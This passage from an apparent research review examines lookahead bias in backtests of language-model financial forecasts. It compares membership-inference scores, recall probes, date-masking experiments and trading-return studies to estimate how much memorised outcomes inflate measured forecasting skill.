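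A model might also have learned useful patterns from the period without memorising any single outcome. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* tests whether GPT-4o has memorised how economic variables correlated with later currency returns. A model trained on later research about which variables predicted exchange rates in the 2010s could apply that knowledge to every month of a backtest, yet still answer "unknown" whenever asked what a currency did.

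### Whether the model has read a text

The familiarity measure in the first version of the paper is called Min-K%, and Shi and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It is one of several "membership inference" methods, which try to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The researcher gives the model the text and records the probability p that it assigned to each token. Common words are easy to predict in any text, so Min-K% uses only the set S of least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20 percent:

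score = average of log p over the tokens in S

In a ten-token headline, the two least probable tokens might have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, which have a geometric mean of 0.02. If the model had memorised the headline, the same two tokens might have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.45, which have a geometric mean of 0.3.

Researchers usually judge such a method by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built for it.

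WikiMIA divides its texts by date, so the texts the models had read were older than the ones they had not. A method could therefore do well just by recognising older language. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues, which found that membership inference barely beat guessing on models trained on the Pile and traced earlier successes to this difference in dates.

In a backtest, the dates always differ in this way. Arunkumar and colleagues used 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to demonstrate the problem in ChronoGPT models, which have known cutoffs. A model cannot have been trained on documents released after its cutoff, but may have been trained on earlier ones. If a score measured membership, the earlier documents should score higher, and the AUC should be above 0.5.

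| Cutoff of the model | Average over all tokens | Min-K% | Min-K%, documents within two years of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| 2015 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 2019 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Several of the scores are far below 0.5, so documents that the model could not have read looked more familiar than ones it might have read. A test that could not detect membership would score near 0.5, not 0.26. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the low scores to changes in the Federal Reserve's language over the decades. Restricting the comparison to documents close to the cutoff helps in three of four cases, but the results remain erratic.

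The researchers could not use these models to test how well Min-K% works when the dates are equal, because nobody knows which of the earlier documents the models were trained on. They instead used their search of OLMo-2's training text. When they compared only documents of the same type from the same year, Min-K% was not distinguishable from guessing at telling documents they had found in the text from those they had not (AUC 0.54). Without that restriction the AUC was 0.77, but they had found 183 of the 189 statements released up to 2022 and only 69 of the 183 minutes, and Min-K% is good at telling statements from minutes (AUC 0.83 for the smaller OLMo-2 model).

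An exact search can miss paraphrases, but the drop from 0.77 to 0.54 is good evidence that the score mostly reflected a document's type and date. In a backtest audit, a high Min-K% score is therefore not proof that the model has read a text, and it is even weaker evidence that the model has memorised the outcome.

### Comparing recall with models that cannot know

A model can also answer a recall probe correctly without remembering the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore used models trained only on earlier text as a baseline when they asked models whether US growth had been above or below 2 percent in a given quarter. The scores are again AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

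For each quarter, one baseline used the ChronoGPT model whose training text ended the year before, and it scored 0.48. The highest baseline score, 0.64, came from a single ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff. Its training text could have included the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters, so memory may have contributed to that score. It scored 0.59 on the other 53. The ChronoGPT model with a 2015 cutoff scored 0.66 on the 37 quarters after its cutoff, so scores well above 0.5 seem possible without memory, although the margins of error are wide.

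The table compares seven modern models with two ChronoGPT models. One of the ChronoGPT models is the baseline that scored 0.48. The other is a small model trained on data up to 2024, so its training data could also have included the outcomes. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Model | AUC | Lead over the memory-free baseline | Lead over ChronoGPT-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.16) |
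| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.24) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.47) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.79 | 0.31 (0.15 to 0.47) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.75 | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.41) | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.50) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.32) |

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the only model whose lead over the memory-free baseline is not significant after correcting for seven comparisons. Its score of 0.66 would look like modest recall next to 0.5, but models without the memory can reach about the same score, which is why the baseline is needed.

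In the last column, four of the leads are significant on their own, but none are after the correction. The modern models may also just be better at answering questions than the small one. The researchers could not establish whether ChronoGPT-2024 has memorised anything, because its score of 0.64 is no higher than that of the model with a 2011 cutoff.

Some of this uncertainty comes from having only 25 years of data. Because strong quarters cluster together, Arunkumar and colleagues shifted the outcomes by whole years against the models' answers and checked how often the shifted outcomes matched the answers as well as the unshifted ones did. With 25 possible positions, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/25, or 0.04. All seven modern models reached this minimum when the researchers compared the same quarter across years, but so did the ChronoGPT model with a 2015 cutoff, whose training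 data could not have covered 37 of the quarters.

This is still the best of the recall tests, because it replaces an assumption about guessing with a measurement. It requires models that resemble the audited one in everything except their training data, and the available ones are much smaller. It also shows only that a model could use a memorised outcome, and the same study found no measurable gain from doing so in its real-time estimates of growth.

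A control model with no memory of the outcomes is falsely reassuring if the input itself contains the answer. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) audits forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Organisers may have entered the enrolment figure in a public registry after the trial ended, even though it looks like part of the plan. The enrolment figure accounted for about three-quarters of the skill of a standard statistical model that had no memory of any trial. Comparing each field with its first registered value exposes this leak.

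The same audit uses a stricter recall probe than most. Models must supply a trial's registration number from a description of its design. A model could wrongly answer yes if asked whether it recognises a trial, but it is very unlikely to guess an eight-digit number. All the models identified most of the trials and recalled many outcomes. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* therefore treats their AUC of 0.92 on past trials as an upper limit on their forecasting ability, which it finds to be real but much more modest.

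### Changing the date and nothing else

Jia's protocol, HindsightBench, measures how the date affects a model's decisions. The model receives a monthly summary of US economic data, with every figure as it stood at the time, and writes eight trading ideas, each with a predicted direction. Jia presents each month in four ways: with the date and other context that would identify the month, with only the date, with neither, and with a false date five and a half years from the real one.

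Jia measures how much more often the model predicts a fall in crisis months than in calm ones. The 11 crisis months come from the financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022, and the 36 calm months from 2013, 2014 and 2017. The date effect is the increase in this gap when the prompt includes the date. For the false dates, Jia calculates the gap twice from the same answers, first sorting them into crisis and calm months by the false date and then by the real one, and subtracts the second gap from the first. A positive result means the pessimism followed the false date and not the data. The table gives both effects in percentage points, and how often the model correctly answered a recall probe about the market.

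| Model | Date effect | False-date effect | Recall correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) | 68% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally good at recalling market movements, but only Claude's answers became more pessimistic when it was given a crisis date. Jia concludes that a model can have a memory without using it. But the evidence for Llama's memory is rather thin, because markets rise more often than they fall, so a model that always answered "up" would also be right more than half the time. Llama did answer much less often from its stated cutoff onwards, which guessing alone wouldn't explain.

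The false dates show convincingly that the pessimism comes from the weights, since the economic data belong to another period, but they do not show that the model used facts from after the as-of date. As in Eliseev and Seleznev's test, a forecaster with no knowledge of later events would also become more pessimistic on seeing a date from November 2008. Jia accepts that the effect need not involve recall of the outcome. HindsightBench is therefore a good test of whether a date changes a model's decisions, but a weaker test of the lookahead bias that matters for a backtest.

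Using four versions of the prompt also separates the effect of the date from that of the other clues. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points and the remaining context widened it by another 19.4. Someone comparing only a full prompt with a masked one would have found the total and attributed all of it to the date.

The results varied with the precision of the model's weights. Companies often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In Jia's tests of Qwen3.6-27B, the date effect was 19.3 points with the 8-bit version and 17.2 with a 4-bit version, but only 5.6 with the 16-bit version, which was no longer significant. Most of the difference came from the prompts without a date, where the 16-bit model was already somewhat more pessimistic about crisis months. Some of the difference may be noise, because the confidence intervals overlap and the 16-bit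 results varied between runs.

The results also depended on how the model was run and how its answers were scored. Kimi K2.6 always reasons at length before answering, and when Jia asked it to date the masked data, it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering for 256 of the 258 months. For another model, accepting answers with a misplaced comma changed the date effect by 5.8 points. An audit therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and an evaluator who runs the same model differently should repeat it. This costs about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model.

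### Checking the written reasons

Zhang and colleagues' claim-by-claim audit needs only the as-of date and the model's written reasons. Some claims, such as timeless truths, are safe whatever the date. For most others, the audit relies on the publication dates of several sources. If a claim mentions only "2023", the audit dates the claim to 31 December 2023, so that it is more likely to flag a safe claim than to miss one it should flag.

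The audit measures each claim's influence on the prediction by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of each contributor's share of a joint result. Suppose a forecast rests on an old claim A and a later claim B. Compared with no claims, A alone moves the prediction by 10 points, B alone by 30, and both together by 50. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. B's value is 35, so the later claim accounts for 35 of the 50 points, or 70 percent of the influence. With 15 claims there are 32,768 subsets, so the researchers estimate the values from a much smaller sample.

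They checked for false alarms with 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. Later claims had only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the influence, which they attribute to invented events that happened to have later dates. On older questions the share was five to nine times higher. The audit also detects leaks through search. When the models could use a search engine with a date filter, the share on the recent questions rose to between 17 and 19 percent, and all of that had to come from the retrieved pages.

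The calculation can completely miss a memory that never appears in the reasons, because Shapley values divide up only the difference between the prediction with all the claims and the prediction with none. The same model makes both predictions with the same weights, so the memory can affect both. Suppose the model has memorised that an event happened and gives it a probability of 90 percent before seeing any claims, then 92 percent after reading several legitimate ones. The audit would divide the two percentage points among those claims and report no leakage, although the memory had produced nearly the whole forecast.

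Zhang and colleagues also turned the audit into a forecasting system, TimeSPEC. It searches for old evidence, removes claims that fail the date check, and has a model make the final forecast from the remaining claims. In the test on basketball salaries, it cut the influence of later claims from 58.5 to 12.8 percent and made the estimates more accurate, probably because it found comparable older contracts. In the test on share rankings at the start of the pandemic, performance fell from 0.704 to 0.613, which the researchers describe as a correction rather than a drawback. They are probably right that much of the lost performance came from memory. But the model that makes the final forecast was still trained on text about the pandemic, so even with every late claim removed from its prompt, 0.613 may not be what an analyst in December 2019 could have achieved.

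## How much remembered outcomes change forecasts

Estimates of how memory affects a model's forecasts range from large gains to small losses. The studies differ in how the model has to use its memory and in how well they rule out other explanations. One of the largest estimates also depends partly on how the researchers calculated it.

### The lookahead premium

Yan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing DatedGPT models with different cutoffs. They asked these and several other models whether each of 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. One signal, s_clean, came from the model whose training text ended the year before the headline. The other, s_late, came from the 2024 model, which could have memorised what the shares did next. The regression was

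next-day return = company effect + date effect + β₁ s_clean + β₂ (s_late − s_clean) + error

The term in brackets is 0 when the two models agree and 1 when, for example, the 2024 model answers "good" and the clean one "neutral". A positive β₂ means that when the models disagreed, shares tended to move the way the 2024 model leaned. Yan and colleagues multiply β₂ by the standard deviation of the disagreement and call the result a lookahead premium, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For the tuned DatedGPT models, β₂ was 0.472 percentage points and the standard deviation was about 0.56, giving a premium of 26.4 basis points (t = 10.65). For the untuned PIT-4B models, the premium was 40.1 basis points (t = 10.98).

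These are large amounts for one day's return, but β₂ can be positive even without memorised outcomes. If two equally good analysts read the same headlines without knowing what happened next, they would make different mistakes. Each analyst's opinion would therefore add information to the other's, and a regression that included both would give both a positive coefficient. The 2024 model's forecasts can add information in the same way.

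The published results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. They imply a correlation ρ of about 0.56 between the two DatedGPT signals. Suppose the 2024 model had predicted returns exactly as well as the clean models, which managed b = 28.3 basis points per standard deviation. The premium would then have been about

b / (1 + ρ) × (SD of the disagreement / SD of s_late) = 28.3 / 1.56 × 1.05 ≈ 19 basis points

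Most of the 26.4 would have appeared even if the later text had been useless. The same calculation gives about 33 of the 40.1 for PIT-4B, whose two signals agree less. Running the regression on two clean models with different cutoffs would be a good check, since neither could have memorised the outcomes.

A simpler measure is how well each signal predicts returns by itself. The table gives the change in the next day's return per standard deviation of the signal, in basis points, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that buys shares with good news and bets against those with bad news.

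| Models | Clean signal | 2024 signal | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, untuned | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT-4B, tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| PIT-4B, untuned | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |

The gains are between 1 and 5 basis points. For the two strongest pairs, each estimate has a standard error of a little over 2 basis points, so the gains are imprecise. By these estimates, the clean models in those two pairs keep 86 to 91 percent of the 2024 models' predictive power. Recency may explain some of the difference, because the clean model for a headline from November 2020 lacks almost a year of news that an analyst would have read.

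### The same models used as vectors

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* got a different result when it used the PIT-4B models to turn Dow Jones newswire articles into vectors instead of asking them for verdicts. It averaged the vectors by company and month, then used past returns to learn how to build a portfolio from them. From 2014 to May 2020, portfolios based on the clean models did about as well as those based on the final model, whose training text covered the whole period.

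The tuned clean models may even have done better than the final model. The researchers regressed each portfolio's monthly returns on another's and measured the return left unexplained. The clean portfolio earned 11.3 percent a year (standard error 3.7) that the final model's portfolio did not explain, while the final model's portfolio earned 4.5 percent (standard error 2.4) that the clean portfolio did not explain. This result comes from one news source and one way of building portfolios, so it is weak evidence that later text harms forecasts, but it is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from memory.

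*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* suggests that later text changes the vectors without making them more useful for predicting returns, because the model learned to predict words. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) makes a related point formally. If ŷ is a return forecast, its lookahead component is

ŷ − E[ŷ | what investors knew at the time]

and this component causes bias only if it varies together with returns that investors could not have predicted. A vector for an article about Kodak's loan might contain some trace of the surge. For the trace to help, a regression trained on earlier months must already have learned that such traces go with rising prices. A model that answers "good" or "bad" makes that connection itself.

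A comparison by He and colleagues had a similar result. Vectors from their ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT models predicted next-day returns about as well as those from a much larger, unrestricted Llama model, and they conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task. The inference is reasonable, since Llama's greater capacity and later knowledge together improved its predictions little. But it applies only to predictions made from vectors. When Yan and colleagues asked an untuned ChronoGPT model for verdicts on headlines, the answers had almost no relation to returns.

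### Trading profits that fade

Studies of automated trading systems report much larger effects. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published systems on Nasdaq-100 shares. All five used GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. Total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the second half of 2024 than in the second and third quarters of 2021, and Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower.

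Li and colleagues chose the two periods because the market rose by similar amounts in each, 13.8 percent in the earlier one and 13.4 percent in the later one. But an index can rise because most shares go up a little or because a few go up a lot, and these are very different conditions for a system that picks shares. They also did not include a strategy without a language model, whose results could have shown how much harder the later period was.

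*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two periods and did include such strategies. Language models advised on a portfolio of five large technology stocks, and the system adjusted the portfolio once a month. Buying and holding all five gained about 25 percent in each period. The table gives each strategy's lead over buying and holding, in percentage points.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
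|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, cutoff January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The unrestricted models lost 15 to 22 points of their lead, which Benhenda attributes to lookahead bias. But random trades and buying recent losers each lost 10 points too, although neither strategy relies on memorised outcomes. If luck or a changed market can account for about 10 points, memory may account for only 5 to 12. This estimate is rough, because the moving-average rule gained 10 points over the same interval.

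The stability of the commercial Pitinf models, whose training text is supposed to end before both periods, gives Benhenda's reading only weak support. The smallest Pitinf model finished within 0.3 points of buying and holding in both periods, and any system that spreads its money evenly would do much the same. Benhenda gives DeepSeek's cutoff as July 2024, but the true date is unpublished and may be late enough for the model to have memorised outcomes from both periods. The experiment covers five companies and six monthly decisions per period, so it is best taken as a proof of concept, as Benhenda calls it.

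Li and colleagues offer other evidence that the returns come from memory. They altered the systems' inputs at 30 dates for each of ten large companies, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with random movements. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same. This shows that the inputs had little influence on the predictions, but a system that always favours famous technology companies would produce the same result without remembering any outcome. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help to distinguish the two explanations.

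In their most direct experiment, they trained two small models further on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55 to 77 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Memory can produce gains of that size when training concentrates on the outcomes in the test, but ordinary pretraining spreads those outcomes among trillions of other tokens.

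### The same trades with and without a name

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) separates the effect of memory from that of market conditions by having several models make each trading decision twice, once with the company's name and the dates shown and once with both masked. A changed market affects a forecast whether or not the model knows which company it is trading. The models decided whether to buy or bet against a share shortly before each of 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026.

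On announcements before the model's training cutoff, a trading agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw names and 1.4 when they were masked. After adjustment for general market factors, showing the names changed the agent's return by +30.3 basis points before the cutoff (95 percent interval +16.5 to +46.2) and by −22.0 after it (−44.9 to +0.2).

This is better evidence than a simple fall in returns, because both versions faced the same announcements. In Wang's data, even an agent that only bought before every announcement would have appeared to lose its skill at the cutoff. That strategy, which requires no model, earned 18.1 basis points per announcement over the whole sample, nearly all of it in 2020, and lost 61.2 from July 2026 onwards.

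However, only Gemini showed the effect. Seeing the name changed the results of three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5.6 Luna) by at most 7 basis points, both before and after their cutoffs. Each model ran once, and memory can't explain the loss after Gemini's cutoff, so differences of 20 basis points may be partly noise.

GPT-5.6 Luna had memorised some of the outcomes. Given only the ticker symbol and the dates, it got the direction right for 59.2 percent of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 percent after it. Trading on its answers for the announcements before the cutoff would have earned 18.5 basis points per announcement. The full agent, which had headlines and other evidence in its prompt, gained almost nothing from seeing the company's name.

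### When knowing the company makes forecasts worse

A company's name can also influence how a model rates a headline by evoking a general opinion of the company that has little to do with the headline. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, call this the distraction effect. Their example is a headline announcing that Google will release its third-quarter 2019 results tomorrow. The headline is neutral, but a model may rate it as good news if its training data shows that Google did well that year.

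Researchers asked GPT-3.5 about two sets of headlines, 129,431 collected from the web and 181,908 from Thomson Reuters. They replaced the names of the company and its main products with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. A simulated strategy bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, usually for a day. From January 2015 to September 2021, inside the model's training period, the masked headlines produced higher returns than the originals in both sets, and the difference was largest for big companies.

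Glasserman and Lin reason that specific knowledge of the next day's return could only help, so the distraction must have hurt more than the memory helped. Overconfidence caused part of the harm. When the model misjudged an original headline but called the masked one neutral, it lost more than it gave up in the reverse case.

The result is the net of two effects, so it does not show that memory was weak. A gain of 10 basis points from memory and a loss of 15 from distraction would give the same result as a gain of 1 and a loss of 6. Some memory could also survive the masking. One masked headline in the paper still mentions *Halo Infinite*, which identifies Microsoft, and the program found nothing to replace in about 22 percent of the web headlines.

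From October 2021 to December 2022, after the training cutoff, masking no longer had a statistically significant advantage, though the evidence was borderline for large companies. Glasserman and Lin infer that most of the distraction came from knowledge of the future, such as how well a company did over the following year. That fits the Google example, but the later period lasted only 15 months, compared with almost seven years for the earlier one, so a similar difference would have been harder to detect.

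### Estimates of GDP growth

Outside company finance, Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect on nowcasts, which are estimates of a quarter's economic growth made before the official figure comes out. A language model read the latest statement or minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and rated the text on five scales, such as how restrictive policy was and how worried the committee seemed about growth. A regression then estimated growth from these ratings and eleven economic indicators, using the figures published at the time.

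They made 150 nowcasts for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, and compared each model's ratings with those of ChronoGPT models trained only on text from before the year of the document. The lookahead premium is the percentage by which the less restricted model lowers the root mean squared error. Across eight models, seven of them modern, it ranged from −0.9 to +3.4 percent. At the largest premium, the typical error fell from 1.96 to 1.90 percentage points of growth.

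All eight confidence intervals included zero, but the test could reliably detect only premiums of at least 8.8 to 13.1 percent. The sign also depended on two unusual years. The premiums ranged from −5.1 to −0.3 percent without 2021, and from 0.0 to +7.7 percent without 2020. Memory doesn't seem to explain this difference, because a ChronoGPT model whose training data ended in 2011, before any of the outcomes, showed much the same pattern.

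Another difficulty is that the nowcasting system was poor at predicting growth. Without any text, its error was 1.91 points, compared with 1.89 for simply using the average of past growth. It was much better at predicting inflation, with an error of 1.15 against 2.41 for the average. For inflation, the premiums ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 percent. The clearest results were for two modern models that did worse than the clean ones, but neither result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

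The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit from memory in this system, but it can't distinguish a benefit of 3 percent from none.

### What an agent decides to look up

Some forecasting systems gather their own evidence, so memory could influence a forecast by changing what they search for. An agent that remembers a company's later success might look for documents that support that outcome, and every citation would still pass a date check. Ye tested this in October 2026 with 48 tasks in which an agent searched old company filings and predicted which of two companies would have faster revenue growth the following year.

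Ye first asked the models for the companies' later revenues without giving them any documents. Qwen3.8-27B came within 5 percent of the correct figure in 49 percent of attempts, and DeepSeek v4-flash did so in 84 percent. Ye predicted that showing the companies' names instead of placeholders would make the agents search more about whichever company they remembered better.

Neither model searched more about the company it remembered better. On the 28 tasks where Qwen's memory of the two companies differed, it searched slightly less about the better-remembered one on all four measures, but the intervals included zero. DeepSeek searched significantly less about the better-remembered company on all four measures, though this result comes from 20 tasks. It may have searched less because it already had an answer, but Ye could not confirm this. When a prompt included one company's future revenue,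 the changes in search were small and not significant.

The filings gave each company's previous revenue, so an agent that also remembered both companies' later revenue could have calculated the answer. Memory should have been especially useful on some tasks, which Ye had chosen because past growth pointed to the wrong company. Yet DeepSeek was right on 29 of the 48 tasks with company names and 29 without them, while Qwen was right on 36 with names and 31 without.

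Memory may still have influenced DeepSeek's answers, because both models could often identify the masked companies. Ye also ran them with extended reasoning switched off. With it on, they might have combined the remembered revenue with the figures in the filings. When the prompt supplied a company's future revenue, the final choice moved towards that company on 17 tasks and away from it on 4. A fact in the prompt seems to affect the answer more readily than the same fact in the weights.

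### Why the estimates differ

Memory should matter most for outcomes that were both widely reported and surprising, because it improves a score most when a forecast made without it would have been badly wrong. A second experiment by Wang fits this. The models estimated the chance that a share price would fall at least another 10 percent after each of 409 sharp falls on bad news. Over all periods, Gemini's agent ranked the cases slightly better with company names than without (0.62 against 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing). For the falls of 2020, the scores were 0.73 and 0.57. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because knowing that a company was an airline would also have helped an analyst in March 2020. Still, the pattern resembles the finding by Gao and colleagues that their measure of recall, Lookahead Propensity, was far higher for 2020 than for 2022.

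The nowcasting experiment, by contrast, left out the second and third quarters of 2020. This probably lowered the measured benefit of memory, because those are the quarters a model is most likely to have memorised and a forecaster who didn't know the outcomes would have got most wrong. Leaving them out is still sensible for estimating a regression, since two such extreme values would dominate it.

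Large companies receive more coverage, which strengthens both the memory of particular outcomes and the general impressions that distracted GPT-3.5. The net effect is therefore not always larger for famous companies, and a study of them could find a gain or a loss, depending on which influence is stronger in the task.

Several of the small estimates are compatible with the larger ones because they come from small samples. Yan and colleagues had more than 61,000 observations and could measure an effect of a few basis points. Arunkumar and colleagues had 50 quarters, and Benhenda had two six-month periods. In the smaller studies, a confidence interval that includes zero will often also include a memory effect large enough to matter.

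The largest differences probably come from what the model is asked to produce. GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right for 57.9 percent of all Wang's announcements when it had only a ticker and dates, while no agent that read the evidence exceeded 54.5 percent. Models used memory less when the prompt contained more information. Similarly, GPT-4o recalled the direction of the S&P 500 when asked what it "was" but not when asked to forecast it. Asking a model to rate a central bank statement or produce a vector for a regression is even further from asking for the outcome directly.

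A benchmark of yes-or-no forecasting questions is close to the direct request, because the model states the probability of an event it may remember. Zhang and Stadie's twin models answered such questions on finance, politics and other general subjects, and the planted outcomes clearly improved their scores. Small effects in vectors and nowcasts are therefore a poor reason to expect small effects in this type of backtest.
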